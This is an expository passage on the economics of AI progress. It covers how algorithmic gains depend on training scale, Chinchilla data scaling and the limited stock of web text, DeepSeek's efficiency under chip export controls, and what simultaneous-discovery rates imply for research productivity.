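The other change that depends on scale is the rule for dividing training compute between parameters and data. Under a 2020 rule from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, the developer would increase each roughly threefold. The two rules nearly agree at some sizes and diverge at larger ones, so following the older rule wastes more compute as training runs grow.

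Extending the curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, gives the following gains over the LSTM. The gains multiply, so each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
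| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gains. MIT FutureTech, Gundlach's laboratory, reported 91% in its summary of an earlier version of the paper, which extended the curves to 2025 training runs. At 10^16 FLOPs, all the improvements together may have produced a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would have given in ten years.

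These totals are very uncertain, because the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the training runs of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. More fundamentally, the LSTM may have had worse settings than the Transformer. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho finds the argument plausible but calls the extrapolation heroic and doesn't think one study settles the question.

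The estimate of the scale-dependent share could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, give the same twofold gain at every scale. This is the largest gain they count as scale-independent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain keeps rising with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOPs, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

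### Methods that look useless in small tests

A method that helps only at large scale may be hard to find with small experiments. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at small scale but helps a lot with more compute. They tested several methods on two models similar to GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

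Layer normalization, a compute-independent method, rescales the numbers inside a network for each input to keep them in a steady range. In the 2016 paper that introduced it, an LSTM with layer normalization needed about 60% of the usual training steps.

Multi-query attention is one of their compute-dependent methods. A Transformer relates each word to earlier words through several parallel "heads", each of which normally stores its own summary of the earlier text. In multi-query attention, the heads share one summary, which saves memory. The table gives the compute the plain model needed divided by the compute the modified model needed, so a value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

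| Method | Type | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A researcher who tested multi-query attention only on the smaller model would probably have dropped it. But the experiments do not show a gain from it on the larger model either, since its value rises toward 1 without passing it. Its main benefit is to make a trained model run faster. In its inventor's tests, it made text generation about 12 times as fast and left training speed almost unchanged. A measure of algorithmic efficiency that counts only training compute misses this benefit.

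The gains from the compute-independent methods also shrank in the larger model. Three of them combined saved a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model, the figure Josephson reported, but only 1.8 in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues can't tell whether the gain levels off or keeps shrinking, because they tested only two sizes and their training runs were far shorter than a full one.

Some methods are valuable mainly because they make a large run possible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained a typical published model design from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOPs. Six years of better designs cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of only 3.7. They argue that this figure understates the value of the work, because larger models and longer runs tend to fail in new ways, such as running out of memory or becoming unstable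 partway through training. A method that prevents these failures shows almost no benefit in a small test.

The Kaplan rule shows how small experiments can mislead researchers. Later studies traced its error partly to the small models that Kaplan and colleagues tested. The other causes were a mistake in counting parameters and a fixed setting for the start of training, both of which researchers could have avoided without a larger budget.

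More compute can also make up for less skill. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. With the compute available then, even a badly built Transformer might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and the advantage would still be obvious. In 2017, seeing it took better judgment and more careful tuning.

### What scale dependence does to the model

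In the simplest model, capability rises in proportion to effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and training compute, *T*:

C = A · T

From here on, *C* stands for capability. Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive that this formula is wrong, because it gives a better algorithm the same value at every scale. They contrast it with an extreme alternative:

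C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, further improvements have no effect until the developer trains with more compute. The table shows an example in arbitrary units.

| | A | T | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold | 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
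| Compute also rises tenfold | 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Both formulas give the same result at the start and at the end, so a history in which algorithms and compute grew together could fit either one. They differ in the middle row, where compute is fixed. Under the second formula, capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

The Transformer lies between these extremes. According to the fitted exponents, the LSTM compute needed to match a Transformer grows in proportion to T^1.39, so 1% more training compute gives 1.39% more effective compute, measured against the LSTM. The first formula would give 1%, and the second would give 2% whenever *A* is above *T*.

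The residual method attributes the additional 0.39% to new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this effect amounts to about 63% a year for developers who keep training the same kind of Transformer with ever more compute.

This lowers the return to research when training compute is fixed. Using an earlier version of the study, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in training runs, but would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOPs. With research effort tripling every year, these rates give an *r* of about 1.1 and 0.6, respectively. Almost all of the gain at 10^18 FLOPs came from the switch to the Transformer, so forecasters can't extend it as a steady yearly rate.

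The difference also matters for governments considering a legal limit on the size of training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, a developer who stays at the limit has 243 times as much effective compute after five years. If efficiency instead doubles every 13 months, the gain is about 25-fold. Forethought concludes that such a limit would remain effective for longer than people had assumed, and that there is less need to restrict algorithmic research as well.

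However, scale dependence can't explain all recent progress. Ho observed in February 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

### Would researchers find other algorithms if compute were fixed?

In reply to the pessimistic forecast for fixed compute, Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large training runs. If compute were fixed, researchers would have no reason to look for an algorithm that helps only at a scale nobody can reach, and no way to confirm that it worked. They would look for ways to get more out of small runs instead. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the conditions inventors face shape what they invent.

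Gundlach and colleagues' choice of methods gives this reply some support. They mostly tested changes that became standard in large language models. Their list would leave out tricks that help only small models, because those would have dropped out of use as models grew. Their finding that most methods give small gains at small scale is therefore weak evidence of what researchers could find if they were looking for small-scale gains.

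The time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which also supports the reply, though faster chips or better data may explain some of the fall. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributed nothing to it, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Patel and Han found a much smaller gain from model design over nearly the same years, but they used different tests, and the developers of the designs they tested had not optimized them for small runs.

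Forethought thinks scale dependence could either lower or raise a forecast of algorithmic progress at fixed compute. The forecast might be lower because past progress at fixed compute was slower. But if each scale has its own set of useful algorithms, the past is a worse guide, and progress could be faster than it suggests. For example, developers who stopped at 10^32 FLOPs might find many algorithms that are useless at the roughly 10^27 FLOPs of today's largest runs. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger, since the leading companies have never had to work with fixed compute for long.

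### DeepSeek under export controls

DeepSeek comes closest to a real test of whether new algorithms need large compute, because American export rules limited the chips it could buy. Sanderson and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3 with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its model, about one-eleventh of the 30.84 million Meta used. Its chips were also H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls can't completely prevent a country from developing models close to the frontier.

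Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure, which covers only the final training run. The experiments behind a final run usually take several times as much compute as the run itself. Sanderson and colleagues also caution that the 11-fold gap reflects both hardware differences and several algorithmic changes.

Of the 17 methods Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek invented 5 and took the other 12 from elsewhere. Even 5 may overstate its contribution, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek could also learn from methods that researchers with more compute had already tested, which would not be possible if compute were scarce everywhere.

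DeepSeek's methods support both sides of the argument about directed research. The company used low-precision arithmetic and memory-saving attention, as one would expect from one short of good chips. But it also relied on mixture-of-experts models, which Sanderson and colleagues classify as compute-dependent because the gains are largest in very large models. The shortage therefore did not push DeepSeek toward methods for small training runs.

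In a 2026 essay, Ho gives another reason not to credit DeepSeek's efficiency to new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so efficiency gains of 10 times a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that their design differences could explain a gain that large.

DeepSeek was short of compute only in comparison with its American rivals. Its final training run alone used the equivalent of 2,000 chips for about two months, enough to run most of the experiments behind the methods on Barnett's list. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money, which suggests he expected more compute to bring more progress. The company's record shows that a developer with several times less compute can stay close to the leaders for a while, but we can't tell from it how fast algorithms would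 improve if nobody's compute grew.

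## How does data enter as an input?

Training with more compute also requires more text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add data to their model as a separate input to capability, beside training compute and algorithmic efficiency. A shortage of text can then limit capability however many chips a company buys. But developers can improve the data they have, for example by removing junk pages, and the residual method includes those gains in *A*.

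Forecasters have to ask where more training text will come from if they treat data as a separate input, or how hard further improvements will be to find if they count data as a product of research.

### How much text a training run needs

Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The result was the scaling law that Ho and colleagues extended in their 2024 study, for a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

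loss = c + a / N^p + b / D^q

Here *c* is the loss that no model can avoid. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so at a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. The best split is the one where shifting a little compute from parameters to text, or back, no longer lowers the loss. As the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows, the best number of tokens per parameter is nearly the same at every budget, because *p* and *q* are nearly equal. With both at about 0.35 and *b* about 2.85 times *a*, the ratio is:

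D / N = 2.85^(1/0.35) ≈ 20

Parameters and text should therefore each grow with the square root of compute.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 6 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 20 trillion | 410 trillion |

The top row is Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their rule. It clearly outperformed an earlier model, Gopher, which had used the same compute to train four times as many parameters on a quarter of the text. Under the rule, the amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so training compute that grows about fourfold a year requires only twice as much text each year.

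The equation also shows how much a shortage of text would limit progress. At the best split, the parameter term and the data term each make up half of the avoidable loss. A developer with no more text can put all its new compute into parameters, but this removes at most the parameter half. By this rule, unlimited compute on a fixed dataset would reduce loss no more than about a 53-fold increase in compute with text growing alongside.

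Parameters and text combine like the inputs of a CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1/(1 + 0.35), or about 0.74. They are therefore complements, to about the same degree as labor and capital in manufacturing.

### Why developers now use more text than the rule prescribes

The Chinchilla rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters. Developers who expect many users therefore train smaller models on more text, as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models deliberately "overtrained".

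Patel and Han estimate that the leading models are overtrained by up to 100 times. If that means 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model has a tenth of the parameters that the rule prescribes for its compute and trains on ten times as much text. Its avoidable loss is about a third higher, but it costs roughly a tenth as much to run. A training run of 10^27 FLOPs would then need about 580 trillion tokens instead of 58 trillion.

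*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a study in which higher-quality text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, figures revised in 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate the stock of public text written by people. Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimate that the index holds 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, may hold 3,100 trillion.

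Once duplicates are removed from this stock, Villalobos and colleagues judge that only 10% to 40% of the remaining text is good enough to train on. But a developer can train on the same text several times, which experiments suggest is worth at most 3 to 15 times as much data. Villalobos and colleagues allow for no more than 5 times. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens, about enough for the run in the last row of the table.

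Training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. If that trend continues, developers will use up the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or somewhat earlier if they overtrain. The stock grows by at most about 10% a year.

Errors in the estimated stock of text change the projected date of exhaustion only modestly, because demand grows so fast. Twice as much text would delay that date by less than ten months. Images and video add the equivalent of about 1,650 trillion tokens, by the same authors' rough count. Even if all of that could replace text, it would delay exhaustion by less than two years.

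Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that limited data already somewhat reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs. According to the paper, progress kept its pace in 2025 because new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for the shortage. This is one researcher's judgment and isn't backed by measurements.

### Data progress counted as algorithmic progress

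Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters who split progress into compute and algorithms should add data as a third term, because a large part of what they credit to algorithms comes from better data. He writes from experience in the field and acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence.

Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). The two have nearly the same design and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 trained on a larger dataset with vast amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that other models wrote to cover the skills benchmarks test. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to catch up if it kept training on the same kind of text.

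Millidge also counts the work that companies buy from doctors, scientists and other experts, who write questions, example answers and step-by-step reasoning for the skills a company wants. More recently, companies have paid for reinforcement-learning environments. Each is a working copy of some software, such as a shopping website or a computer terminal, with tasks and a way to score the results. The model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored well. The attempts serve as training data, so one environment can supply as many examples as the developer has compute to generate.

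Better data of this kind partly changes what a model is good at. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still beats Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody tests. A residual calculated from benchmarks therefore includes the effect of choosing data that resembles the benchmarks. This ties measured algorithmic progress to the test even more strongly than the choice of an easy or hard target does.

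Millidge proposed settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a small version of this experiment in 2026. At 10^19 FLOPs, the 2025 dataset gave the same test score as the 2019 dataset with a twelfth of the compute, whereas better model designs reduced compute only by the factor of 3.7 reported earlier. The 2019 dataset consisted of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset came from a crawl of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

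The result supports part of Millidge's argument, but Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, expert answers or reinforcement-learning environments. They used tiny models and tested them mostly on fairly easy multiple-choice questions. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk, so filtering probably helps it more than it helps a large one. The gains from design and data also overlap. Multiplying them gives a factor of 44, but the newest design and dataset together saved only a factor of about 15.

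### Does research make the same text go further?

Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues as evidence against a data shortage. They interpret it as showing that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that newer algorithms let a model learn as much from less text.

The estimates in that study support this. The fitted rates are about 0.06 for *m* and 0.9 for *n*, so each year a parameter became worth about 6% more and a token about 2.5 times as much. If that continued, a developer with a fixed dataset would see its effective data grow about 2.5-fold each year, more than the doubling that the Chinchilla rule requires.

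Those separate rates are imprecise, however, and the study could not determine how much of the gain came from algorithms that learn more from each page and how much came from better text. Algorithms that learn more from each page would work on any text, so a fixed stock would keep gaining value. Choosing better pages uses up the stock that Villalobos and colleagues counted, and the gain ends once developers have found the best ones. The experiment by Patel and Han suggests that selection accounts for a good part of the gain, at least in small models.

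Forethought gives a separate reason to expect software progress to continue without more data. Data doesn't limit the number of experiments the way compute does, because running more experiments at once requires more chips, while every experiment can use the same text. Forethought accepts that data quality may become harder to improve. Filtering and expert answers bring a dataset closer to the level of the best human work, but beyond that level there is no human work to copy. Forethought expects progress to slow at that point but not stop, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. A model trained by reinforcement learning can therefore surpass the people who built its environment.

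### Data from using AI systems

Some data exists only because somebody did a job and recorded it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which companies gain data about a task, such as preparing legal cases, by performing it. In the model, the productivity of machines at a task is proportional to *D*^η, where *D* is the data accumulated on that task and η (eta) is between 0 and 1, so each additional record helps less than the last. Companies automate a task once machines do it more cheaply than people.

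For one automated task with a fixed amount of machinery, this produces a familiar equation. Output is proportional to *D*^η, and output is also the rate at which new data arrives:

dD/dt = constant × D^η

This is the Jones equation with constant effort and η in place of φ. The stock of data therefore keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate. In the full model, with the amount of machinery fixed, the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking, but each halving takes longer than the last. Growth becomes explosive only when companies also reinvest their output in more machinery.

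Machines may never take over every task if tasks can replace one another easily enough, because capital can then concentrate in the tasks that already have plenty of data. Data that is useful across tasks removes this obstacle if a chain of related tasks links them all.

These results are theoretical and don't include estimates of η. They also assume that a machine's economic productivity rises in step with the fall in its statistical loss, which Farboodi and colleagues call a substantial assumption. Their account of the starting problem does not need it. An AI system that can't yet do a task produces no records of doing it, so companies first have to pay people for examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

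### Which kinds of data can keep growing

| Kind of data | What more of it requires | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | People writing more | Grows by 0% to 10% a year |
| Better filtering | Researchers and experiments | Largely a one-time gain |
| Repeated text | Training compute | Worth 3 to 15 times the data at most |
| Synthetic text | Compute to generate it | In wide use, but with no public measurement of the gain |
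| Expert answers | Money and experts' time | Limited by the skill of the best experts |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Engineers, money and compute | No known ceiling, and AI systems may help build them |
| Records of use | Customers using the system | Grows with deployment, once the system can do the task |

Expert answers and environments behave most like an ordinary input, because a company can buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues also think that data for post-training is easier to expand than data for pretraining. But experts can't produce nearly as much text as the web. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell such data, at about $1 billion each. If an expert costs $100 and writes 1,000 tokens an hour, their combined $2 billion would buy 20 billion tokens, or 0.2% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. Paid data is therefore worth its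 price only if it teaches skills that web text covers badly.

AI companies do not publish what they spend on data, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no outside estimates. Millidge guesses that this spending grows three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute. If he is right, counting data as part of research effort would barely change the estimated return to research, because all the inputs would be growing at about the same rate.

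The larger uncertainty is how much of past progress came from gains that can't be repeated. In the experiment by Patel and Han, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same share applied to the leading models and the gains from data ended, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and an *r* of 1 would fall to about 0.35. If companies could keep buying equally useful data, *r* would stay near 1.

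Patel and Han suggest inferring the value of data by comparing what laboratories pay data suppliers with what they spend on compute and researchers. The elasticities of labor and compute are derived from spending shares in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues suggest building partial estimates from the accounts of suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI, though these would miss the environments and synthetic text that laboratories make themselves.

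## What does simultaneous discovery in machine learning show?

If laboratories produce algorithms from staff, computers and data, laboratories with similar inputs should often arrive at the same algorithm at about the same time. Sociologists call this multiple discovery and have long used it to argue that ideas do not depend on particular individuals. When two groups reach an idea independently, neither was necessary to it. The idea depended on conditions both groups shared, such as earlier findings, suitable equipment and a problem many people wanted to solve.

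### The argument and its history

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber published an influential version of this argument in 1917. Five years later, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. For example, five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six the electric railway. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961. Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that scientists, historians, lawyers and Marxists had also arrived at the argument itself independently during the previous century and a half.

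According to Merton, a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. In the Jones equation, these conditions correspond roughly to the level of efficiency already reached and to research effort.

Merton thought that even when a discovery had only one discoverer, other scientists had usually been working toward the same result and stopped when they heard about it.

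He still thought genius mattered, because although other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, it would have taken many of them. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in 30 multiple discoveries, according to *Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*. A production function can represent such a person as many units of research labor.

The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined several lists into a catalog of 1,546 simultaneous discoveries. The number of discoverers per case followed a Poisson distribution, which appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success.

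But these lists contain only multiples. They prove that several people can have the same idea, and they leave open how often it happens.

### Measured rates

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that also count the discoveries only one group made. In a 1966 survey by Warren Hagstrom, 1.2% of academics said that someone had already beaten them on their current project. Since the average project is about half finished when surveyed, Clancy doubles this to about 2.5% for a whole project. The rate in structural biology is similar. Researchers there deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database before publication, so economists can see when two teams have worked on the same one.

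Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) looks only at famous inventions. Potter took about 190 from a Wikipedia timeline covering 1800 to 1970 and searched the history of each for independent efforts to invent it. In 72 cases, two or more efforts succeeded or came close. The number rises to 105 when serious attempts that failed and early descriptions of a workable design are included.

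| Evidence | What counts as a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,947 academics, 1966 | Someone else finished the project first | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams studied closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two papers introduced the same technical term in one year | 5.6% |
| Biomedical papers | Later papers regularly cite the two together | 0.03% |
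| US patents, 1998–2014 | Two applicants disputed who invented first | 0.02% |
| Famous inventions, 1800–1970 | Two efforts succeeded or nearly did | 38% |

Clancy settles on a simultaneous discovery rate of 2% to 3% in science. The 5.6% estimate is probably too high because it counts cases where authors used their own new term in two papers. The rate for biomedical papers is too low because the method can detect only papers with several citations, but the calculation divides by all 29 million papers in the database.

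### What a rate of 2.5% implies

Suppose that, in a given period, the number of groups that reach each findable idea follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*. The formulas are then:

share of ideas that nobody finds = e^(−m)

share of found ideas with two or more finders = 1 − m / (e^m − 1)

If 2.5% of found ideas are multiples, *m* is about 0.05, so researchers missed about 95% of the ideas they could have found in that period. If *m* is 1, about 42% of found ideas are multiples and researchers missed 37%. The last column of the table shows the result of doubling research effort, which doubles *m*.

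| m | Ideas nobody finds | Multiples among found ideas | More ideas found if effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 0.89 | 41% | 38% | 41% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 37% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 5% |

The second row matches Potter's rate for famous inventions. When multiples are rare, most ideas are still available, so doubling the effort finds almost twice as many. Once multiples are common, additional groups mostly repeat others' discoveries.

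This model gives a value for λ, the exponent on research effort in the Jones equation. A 1% rise in effort raises the number of found ideas by m / (e^m − 1) percent, which equals the share of found ideas with only one finder. So λ is about 0.975 if 2.5% of discoveries have more than one finder, and 0.62 if 38% do. A higher share of multiple discoveries suggests both that ideas are more inevitable and that one more researcher adds less.

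Duplicated work still has value. If *m* is 1, researchers find 63% of the ideas. Halving their effort to reduce duplication would lower this to 39%. Merton warned governments against this mistake in 1963, when funders wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication". He thought duplication might be wasteful on routine problems but not on basic ones, where each additional group raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

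### Why the recorded rates are too low

Groups that are beaten to a discovery often drop the work and leave no record of it. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote that he abandoned a set of questions after seeing that several authors had begun to follow the same line. Suppose *m* is 1, so that 42% of found ideas are multiples, but nine in ten beaten groups give up without publishing. Only 5.6% of found ideas would then appear as multiples in the published record.

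Hagstrom's survey question misses scientists who gave up on a project, because their current project is a new one. The protein database misses teams that stopped before they had a structure to deposit. Patents are even worse at recording abandoned work, because only one inventor can win a patent, whereas several teams can share credit in science, as INSEAD Knowledge notes. An inventor who finds an existing patent has little reason to continue.

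### Why unequal ideas break the calculation

The Poisson example gives every idea the same *m*, but promising ideas attract more researchers. Among proteins, the most popular cluster received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Proteins with several independent discoverers also earned more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17.

An average rate can therefore hide large differences between minor and major ideas. If there were 10,000 minor ideas with an *m* of 0.03 and 5 major ideas with an *m* of 2, about 2.5% of all found ideas would be multiples, the same rate as before. But researchers would find 86% of the major ideas and only 3% of the minor ones, and 69% of the major ideas they found would be multiples.

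The frequency of simultaneous discovery helps us estimate whether someone else would have made a discovery if the first discoverer had never worked on it. Clancy calculates that if someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of making a discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 54% to 67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, it falls to 12%. He concludes that the main advances in knowledge are robust to the loss of their first discoverer, but smaller ones are not.

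Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Potter offers weak evidence against this worry. His list includes discoveries like electrical induction, whose importance people recognized late, and simultaneous discoveries are still common across the full list. He did not compare the late-recognized discoveries with the rest, because it is hard to judge in hindsight what people expected to be important.

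Wars provide a partial test, because they cut scientists off from one another. During the First World War, the two sides cited each other's papers 85% less than before, and their research topics drifted apart. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

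According to *Convergence*, six teams of nuclear physicists, separated by secrecy or by the Second World War, each found the formula for the conditions of a nuclear chain reaction. They all wanted the same result and knew roughly where to look. Only two used the formula in their experiments, so the same discovery led to different outcomes.

### Cases from machine learning

Clancy's review gives no estimate of the rate of simultaneous discovery in machine learning. The familiar examples come from the field's accounts of its own history and, like the early sociologists' lists, can't establish a rate. They are still useful for judging how independently the groups worked.

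Variational autoencoders are among the clearest cases of simultaneous discovery. These are neural networks that learn to compress data into a few numbers and to generate new examples from such numbers. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published the method in December 2013, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra published essentially the same method in January 2014. The second group had almost no time to read the first paper, repeat the work and write it up. Both groups could draw on the same earlier research in statistics and neural networks.

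It is harder to say whether highway networks and residual networks were a simultaneous discovery. Both let signals bypass some of a network's layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber described highway networks in May 2015, and Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft described residual networks that December, so the first design could have influenced the second. The designs also differ in that a highway network learns how much of each signal to let through, while a residual network adds the signal back. The residual network, which is simpler, became standard.

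Several people discovered backpropagation over a much longer period. It calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter a network's error, so that training can adjust all the parameters at once. Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos worked on it in his 1974 thesis. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known among neural network researchers in 1986. Merton's theory allows for such cases, because a discovery can go unnoticed when first published, and repeated discovery makes it more likely that a field eventually takes it up. But the 16-year gap also means that progress depended on more than whether someone had found the idea.

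### Copying and knowing that something is possible

Reasoning models look like a recent case of simultaneous discovery. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published their reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, within days of each other. These two may have been independent of each other, but not of o1.

Even where OpenAI kept its methods secret, the later groups had the advantage of knowing that the result was achievable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, a barrier that other runners broke soon after the first person did. A research manager who knows that a method works somewhere can justify spending more on it and keep going after early failures.

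AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is another example. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

Followers may also need less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much, including the training of the older model on which OpenAI probably built it. If the difference is real, part of it could come from DeepSeek not having to discover the approach, but it may also have had more efficient methods.

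If a final training run takes three months, as in Epoch AI's example, a laboratory that started after o1's release and finished within four months would have had about a month to work out the method. Either the followers' final runs were shorter or some of them were already working on something similar. In the second case, o1's release made them more confident in an idea they already had. Each company's start date would show which explanation is right, but companies rarely publish it.

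Potter found the same problem with older inventions. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanizing rubber, which makes it more durable, but Hancock apparently started only after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear had made it. Similarly, a laboratory can study a competitor's released model and sometimes train on the model's answers.

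Even researchers who work separately usually share information. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied patents related to mobile phone standards. Engineers from competing companies met about every two months to develop these standards, and the organizers recorded who attended and what they discussed. Companies with access to the same meeting documents were more likely to file similar patents afterwards. Among inventors who had attended the same meeting in person, the likelihood of similar inventions rose up to fivefold, to as much as 2.3%. Selection could explain part of this, since companies send engineers to meetings on subjects they already work on.

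Machine learning researchers have more ways to share information than these engineers did. They read one another's papers, gossip and move between companies. Many of their simultaneous discoveries therefore probably come from shared knowledge rather than independent work. In the idea production function, φ, the exponent on the level already reached, captures the effect of that knowledge.

### Ideas that waited for hardware

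Some ideas existed long before anyone could make much use of them. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, are a well-known example in machine learning. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet, the leading image recognition system of 2012, was also a convolutional network, but it had far more parameters, training images and computing power, and the extra computing power made the old idea valuable.

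In an older case that Potter describes, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a concept for a transistor in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built a working one from the materials of his time. Bell Labs discovered his patent only when it applied for its own in 1948.

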